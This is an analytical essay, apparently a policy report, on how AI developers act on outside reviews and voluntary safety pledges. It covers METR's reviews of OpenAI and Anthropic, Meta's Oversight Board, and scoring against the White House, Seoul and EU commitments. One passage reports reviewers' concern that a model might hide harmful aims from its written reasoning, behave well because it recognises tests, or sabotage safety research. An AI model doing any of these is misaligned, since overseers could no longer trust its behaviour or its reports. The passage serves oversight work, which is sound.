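| Use a stronger set-up, which picks the best of several attempts, in all evaluations | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from full reruns |
| Drop one biology test from the criteria, because it reflects real-world risk imperfectly | The test gave a unique signal, and wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
| Compare refusals by open and closed models | Closed models had mostly not refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

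OpenAI published reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on, though METR says the company explained its refusals to METR directly. None of the three matches METR's urgent items, so they probably came from the other reviewers. Companies can't always accept every recommendation, because reviewers sometimes disagree. One of the three was to remove the biology test, while METR asked for further checks on it and a justification for including it.

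OpenAI was clearly selective and gave priority to the recommendations METR considered urgent. By METR's grading, it implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11. A random choice of eight of the 17 would include at least five urgent ones only about 4% of the time. The urgent recommendation OpenAI did not finish implementing would have let outsiders check its judgement of when a model is too dangerous.

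### How the scope shaped the score

OpenAI set the limits of the review in advance. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve how OpenAI drew out the model's dangerous abilities or add evaluations. They also had to be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed mitigations, which is why METR's list contains one. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or consider whether OpenAI should release it.

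Limiting reviewers to requests that fit into three weeks raises the adoption rate, because they leave out those that would take longest. British select committees sometimes hold back too, but by choice, whereas here OpenAI set the limit. OpenAI still adopted only about half of the 17 requests, though it may not have had time for all of them even if each was feasible by itself.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says the approval process did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. In discussing the criteria for High, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because the company treats drafts as confidential. The removed comparison concerned the item on which the two counts appear to differ.

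The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require assessors to get written approval before publishing, and they make the agreement's terms confidential. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed three of them, in one case only a single section. METR classes its objections as minor (very unlikely to change a report's conclusion), significant (adding real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion) or critical (probably overturning it). It found no critical issues in any of the three. Anthropic revised its reports in response, so the number of objections before and after the revisions gives a rough measure of uptake.

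| Review | Issues before revision | Issues after revision | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 35% |
| Section on automated research, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | 22% |

The October figure is a net change. Some of the final 12 issues were new, so Anthropic must have settled more than 11 of the original ones. The May figures count corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make but had not yet seen.

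These shares are similar to the 47% for gpt-oss. Applied to all four reviews, the estimator that gave 0.45 for the British inquiries gives a clustering coefficient of about −0.01, effectively zero. If the true value were 0.45, the share of objections settled in each review would typically differ from the average by about 34 percentage points, but the four shares all lie between 22% and 48%. Four reviews are a small sample, and an objection to a draft isn't quite the same as a recommendation, but neither company settled all or none of the objections in any review.

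Anthropic's pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model penalised for visible bad reasoning may learn to hide it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A tally of recommendations would not include this change, because METR had only asked for information.

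Anthropic (2025) confirms that it edited the pilot report in response to reviews. One of these came from its own Stress-Testing Team, so the edits can't all be attributed to METR.

METR still had three significant objections to the final version. It thought the model might pursue harmful aims without stating them in its reasoning, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. It recommended that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly, share them with reviewers, and check its monitoring systems against models deliberately trained to misbehave.

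### Edits came more easily than experiments

The review of the Opus 4.6 report most clearly shows what a company changes when time is short. METR sent its draft review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR (2026) published a review of each version and recommended that readers use the earlier review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the issues that the revision settled. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and METR objected that other stages could produce them too. METR also wanted the company to say more precisely what abilities a model would need for sabotage. Two of the minor issues were about sentences whose reasoning Anthropic had not spelled out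 and, like the others, could be settled with better wording.

The objections that remained mostly called for new research, which Anthropic could hardly have done in six days. In its second review of the same report (2026), METR still thought Anthropic had not shown how far the model recognised tests and changed its behaviour in them. It also still wanted stronger evidence on the limits of the model's abilities, for which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

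The effort a change requires doesn't fully explain whether a company adopts it, though. METR wanted Anthropic to add one sentence to its list of key assumptions, stating that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale. Anthropic had included that assumption in the 2025 report, but it was still missing from the revised version.

METR compared two versions of a document, so its count is weak evidence of what Anthropic did outside that document. For example, METR advised Anthropic to expand monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%, but neither review records whether Anthropic did so.

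The survey came up again in May, when METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research. The survey had asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer they could choose was that the chance was below 50%, so even if all of them had chosen it, they could have thought the chance was 40%. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a less sceptical answer, and Anthropic then contacted them individually.

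In March, METR wrote that all five changed their answers after this follow-up. Two months later, it reported that one had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had been wrong to write that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this error, along with an omission of the word "modest". It also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. Anthropic could act on these recommendations only in a later survey.

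METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had reported that the model had automated a key field. That reasoning is sensible for a model already on the market, but nobody could use it to decide whether to release a new one.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous. METR reports one rewording in the first review, to protect confidential information, and no redactions in the second. METR wants to end the general veto.

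Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered events up to 15 July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, can request an external review of such reports. It had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic included a review by its own model, Claude, which is no substitute for an outside reviewer. METR's review of the February report appeared months after the report did, so an outside review of the August report could still follow.

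### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has a much longer record of answering outside advice, though on a different subject. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta promises to reply publicly to each recommendation within 60 days and lists each reply.

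Meta can reply to an Oversight Board recommendation in five ways. It can implement it in full, implement it in part, assess whether it is feasible, state that it already does the work, or take no further action. Between January and early June 2026 it answered 21 recommendations. It agreed to implement four in full and nine in part, was assessing three, refused one, and said it was already doing four. On Caygill's scale, those last four would also count as full acceptances, doubling the total to eight. Meta's separate category for them makes it easier to see how much the board changed.

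Seven of the 21 replies are dated 8 May and concern AI-generated content and misinformation in crises. Meta partly agreed to three recommendations on detecting and labelling AI content, was assessing two, and said it already followed another. It refused to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, arguably the largest change recommended. If the seven recommendations came from one decision, as the shared date and subject suggest, Meta's response is a clear case of selective uptake.

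Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025 gives the latest totals, by status, for the recommendations Meta was tracking in that period.

| Status, second half of 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |
| Total | 89 |

These 89 are only some of the recommendations that Meta has answered, which numbered 326 by the end of 2025 according to Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Meta stops reporting on recommendations once it has finished them, so 21 out of 89 is not a lifetime completion rate. Meta also uses "in progress" for proposals that it is still assessing. At least 12 recommendations that it answered between June and August 2025 still had that status in June 2026, including one to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules on hateful conduct.

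Published success rates for the Oversight Board differ mainly in what they count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has committed to implementing 80% of the board's 326 recommendations or exploring whether it can. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of more than 300. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) is stricter, counting a recommendation as implemented only if published information shows it. On that test, Meta had fully implemented 60 and partly implemented 47, and had only reported progress on another 89. These three groups total 196, while 75% of 300 would be 225. MediaPost's figure covers another year, but it probably also includes work that Meta had promised or begun.

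The board sometimes specifies what Meta must do for a recommendation to count as implemented. For example, it recommended letting moderators see every image in a post, and said it would consider this done when Meta shared internal documents showing the change. METR could not set such a condition for OpenAI's thresholds, which the company kept private.

Some of the advice has had measurable effects. Following the board's guidance, Meta began giving users more specific notices when it removes content after a government reports a breach of local law. Turner reports that over one year the rate at which users received notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

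### Who chooses the reviewer and the question

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for money, just as outside reviewers of AI models depend on developers for access. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the company has extended its funding, which goes into the board's trust. But the board is a permanent body and selects many of its cases from users' appeals, so Meta doesn't control its whole agenda. Still, Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the board has admitted to frustrations.

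Reviewers of AI models have less independence. OpenAI invited its reviewers and specified at least the types of recommendations they should make. Anthropic wrote the arguments that METR assessed, though METR could propose other tests and criticise the choice of evidence. A company that expects a harsh review can choose not to invite one, and it could use a veto to keep a bad one private. The published cases therefore probably come from companies that were more willing than most to hear criticism, and from reviews that went fairly well.

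METR wrote all four reviews, which cover only two companies, so their similar rates of uptake may reflect how METR works as much as how AI companies behave. Groups that score companies against shared codes cover more firms, but a score for a company's policies doesn't show how the company responded to particular advice. The four reviews also can't show what the companies would have changed without METR, since both had internal staff checking the same work.

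The largest gap in these cases is that no reviewer told a company its main conclusion was wrong. METR agreed with Anthropic all three times that the risk was low, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release gpt-oss. Accepting half of a friendly reviewer's suggestions takes some staff time and a few awkward paragraphs. Delaying a finished model on a reviewer's advice would be a much bigger concession, and no reviewer asked for that in these four reviews.

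## Scoring AI companies against shared codes and pledges

Researchers can compare far more companies than METR has reviewed by scoring them all against the same text. They split the text into requirements, look for evidence that each company meets each one, and add up the results. One such text is the EU's code for AI developers, which is an expert report addressed to companies because independent experts drafted it. The other two are sets of pledges that companies made to the White House and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which are promises rather than advice.

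### Turning a pledge into 30 questions

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. One indicator is whether a company has an "insider threat detection program", and another is whether it protects children.

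That gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. For each pair, two researchers separately checked what the company had published by the end of 2024 and gave a 1 if it showed that the company had kept its promise and a 0 if it didn't. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%. This is only moderate agreement, since two people giving a 1 at random to about half the pairs would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 pairs and settled on a score. Vague wording caused much of the difficulty. For example, Meta got a 1 for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

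A 0 can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish. Wang and colleagues defend counting silence as failure because the companies made their promises publicly and control what they disclose. That is a fair standard for transparency, but the scores are a poor measure of conduct wherever a company has good reason to keep quiet.

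Companies' silence about their practices probably doesn't explain all the low scores. A year after the first pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and reporting publicly. Wang and colleagues consider their results largely consistent with these findings.

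The pledge's scope also complicates scoring. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, and the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. A company that had released no model powerful enough to be covered could argue that several of its promises had not yet taken effect.

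### Which promises the companies kept

The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

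| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score, for watermarking, is inflated because the scorers automatically gave the points to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

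The lowest average score is for securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Wang and colleagues give this average as 23% in their results and 17% in their abstract, and it is the lowest either way. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks on security in their table but zero in their text.

When each company's 30 scores form one group, the clustering coefficient is about 0.12, so a company that had kept one promise was only slightly more likely than average to have kept another. When the scores are grouped by indicator, the coefficient is about 0.33, or 0.27 without the four watermarking indicators. The specific promise is therefore a better predictor of the result than the company that made it, which means the companies were selective and often failed to keep the same promises.

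### Signing the EU's code whole or in part

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

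A company can sign the whole code, sign some chapters or refuse, but it can't choose among the measures within a chapter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the law, and the Commission will concentrate on checking that they follow it. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way and may face more requests for information. They are expected to explain how their measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with those in the code. Meta can therefore reject the whole code and still have to account for its contents in detail, much as the Pentagon had to justify each recommendation of the AI commission that it refused.

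The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separately because xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission doesn't show which chapters the others signed, and some of the 21 may have signed only the other two because small developers don't need the safety chapter.

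xAI, one of the two holdouts, said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta, the other, refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Google signed despite objecting to parts of the rules, and warned that the AI Act could have unintended consequences (The Decoder, 2025, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

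Eight leading Western developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) mostly signed either all of the code or none of it. Six appear to have signed all three chapters, one signed a single chapter and one signed none. Treating each company as a group of three decisions gives a clustering coefficient of about 0.77. Eight companies are a small sample, and the terms of the code reward signing all of it. The coefficient also measures acceptance, whereas the 0.12 for the White House pledges measures something closer to implementation. The contrast resembles the one in the Australian banking reforms, which the government accepted almost whole and then carried out in pieces.

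The number of signatories has also fallen, from about 26 on 1 August 2025 (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025) to 22 a year later, including xAI. Companies may withdraw at any time, but mergers or corrections to the list could also explain the drop.

### What changed in August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year its AI Office received information from companies and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and have models withdrawn from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement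 powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office still prefers to start with dialogue and planned to intensify it.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after several hacking incidents involving AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers the Commission did not name and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues.

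Outside scorers can only give a silent company a 0, and they can't tell whether it has something to hide. The Commission can request information, and a company that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer now risks a fine. The Commission may keep the answers confidential, though.

In late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, fines and market removal if the answers are inadequate. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

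The code also limits how far signatories can excuse themselves by pointing to the risks of other companies' models. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they could use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses concern the risk a model adds to what already exists. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports this from the Office's account of the meeting. The limit matters because the largest developers have been making their voluntary safety promises depend on their rivals.

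### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul pledge

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) documents that shift. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its July index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling far more capable AI. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five completed.

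Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Wang and colleagues' binary scores are easier for someone else to check. The index takes quality into account, so a thin safety plan earns less than a detailed one, but its results depend much more on who the graders are.

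The index also lets readers check one part of the Seoul pledge. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising among other things to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Seven of them are among the nine companies in the index.

| Company | Grade (score out of 4.3) | Signed in Seoul | Safety framework published by June 2026 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
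| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Yes, as Google | Yes | Signed, as Google |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | Yes, as Zhipu | No | Not listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | No | No | Not listed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | Not listed |
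| Mistral | F (0.33) | Yes | No | Signed |

Five of the seven Seoul signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories had. If signing made no difference, five frameworks spread at random among the nine companies would produce this pattern one time in six. The law may also have motivated companies more than the pledge did, since the institute notes that they expanded their frameworks as deadlines under EU and American state laws approached. Mistral signed both the Seoul pledge and the EU code, but it had not published a framework and came last in the index, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what a company has done.

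The frameworks also vary greatly in quality. Anthropic earned a B− in this area and xAI a D. The graders objected that the danger thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders cannot tell when a company should act. They also noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group and that Meta's framework gives its board no power over model releases.

Four of the five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had also weakened or dropped a pledge to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger line. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One grader wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals.

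In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But all three want rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. This position has some logic, because if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer and the careful developer loses its influence. The institute points out that nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Under the new position, no company has to do anything until the others agree, whereas the old pledges could have bound a company acting alone.

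Tallies of published frameworks would miss this retreat, because a company that replaces a strict framework with a looser one scores "yes" before and after the change. Deloitte's audit of Australian governments could miss reversals in the same way.

### How far to trust the grades

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and that it mostly sees what they choose to disclose. Companies rarely discuss the security of their model weights. The institute therefore left the topic out, while Wang and colleagues gave silent companies a 0, and neither approach shows how well companies protect their models.

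The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the index, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders evidence they would otherwise lack, and taking part is itself one of the indicators.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. This panel may therefore mark plans for controlling advanced AI more harshly than other graders would. The panel is less likely to have invented the retreat on pauses, since anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

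Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models such as its own, whose users can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a reasonable objection to indicators about safeguards a developer controls after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework. A developer of open models can write one as easily as any other company, and Meta, which also has a long record of releasing open models, has done so.

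### Do companies keep only what suits them?

Critics of voluntary pledges often claim that companies keep the promises that help their business and drop the rest. The White House commitment on public reporting is the clearest test of this claim because companies promised to publish, so not publishing breaks the commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models, and 15 stated which uses they consider inappropriate. Only seven reported on risks to society, and only five published safety evaluations.

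This fits the claim, but the companies' resources may explain part of it. All five companies that published safety evaluations belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are among the richest developers. Smaller companies may have run few evaluations to publish.

A company would be badly hurt if its model weights were stolen, so commercial interest should make security one of the best-kept promises, yet security has the lowest score. The most likely reason is that companies protect their weights better than they say in public. Programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws are also useful to a company and easy to advertise, but eight of the 16 companies scored zero on them.

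Companies' own accounts can be too generous, however. Meta claimed to have met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people who find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic lists each of its commitments on a web page beside the actions it has taken, which at least lets outsiders check them one at a time.

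The EU code gives mixed support to the claim that companies accept the easy parts of a code and reject the costly ones. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, judges the transparency and safety chapters easy to follow because they add little to what developers already do. The copyright chapter is costlier because it reduces the supply of training data and raises its price. xAI rejected the copyright chapter, which fits the claim, but it also rejected the transparency chapter. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the copyright chapter even though they need training data as much as xAI does.

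The companies that signed had a commercial reason to do so, because the code makes it simpler to show that they are obeying the law. But if pleasing a regulator counts as a commercial benefit, commercial interest can explain almost any decision. A proper test would have independent raters grade each requirement's cost and benefit to the company before seeing who had complied, which none of these studies did.

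Meta's choices suggest a narrower version of the claim, that companies sign up to what they already do. After refusing the general-purpose code, Meta joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. It presented this as a continuation of labelling work it had begun in February 2024. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that the first companies to sign the White House pledges scored higher (69% on average, against 45% for the second group) because their practices already matched the pledges. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so it isn't possible to tell from the study whether the pledges changed anything.

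A company that helps to write a pledge can shape it to suit itself. In late September 2026 President Trump unveiled an AI accord with technology companies. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the accord with the European rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, although both had signed the EU's more demanding code.
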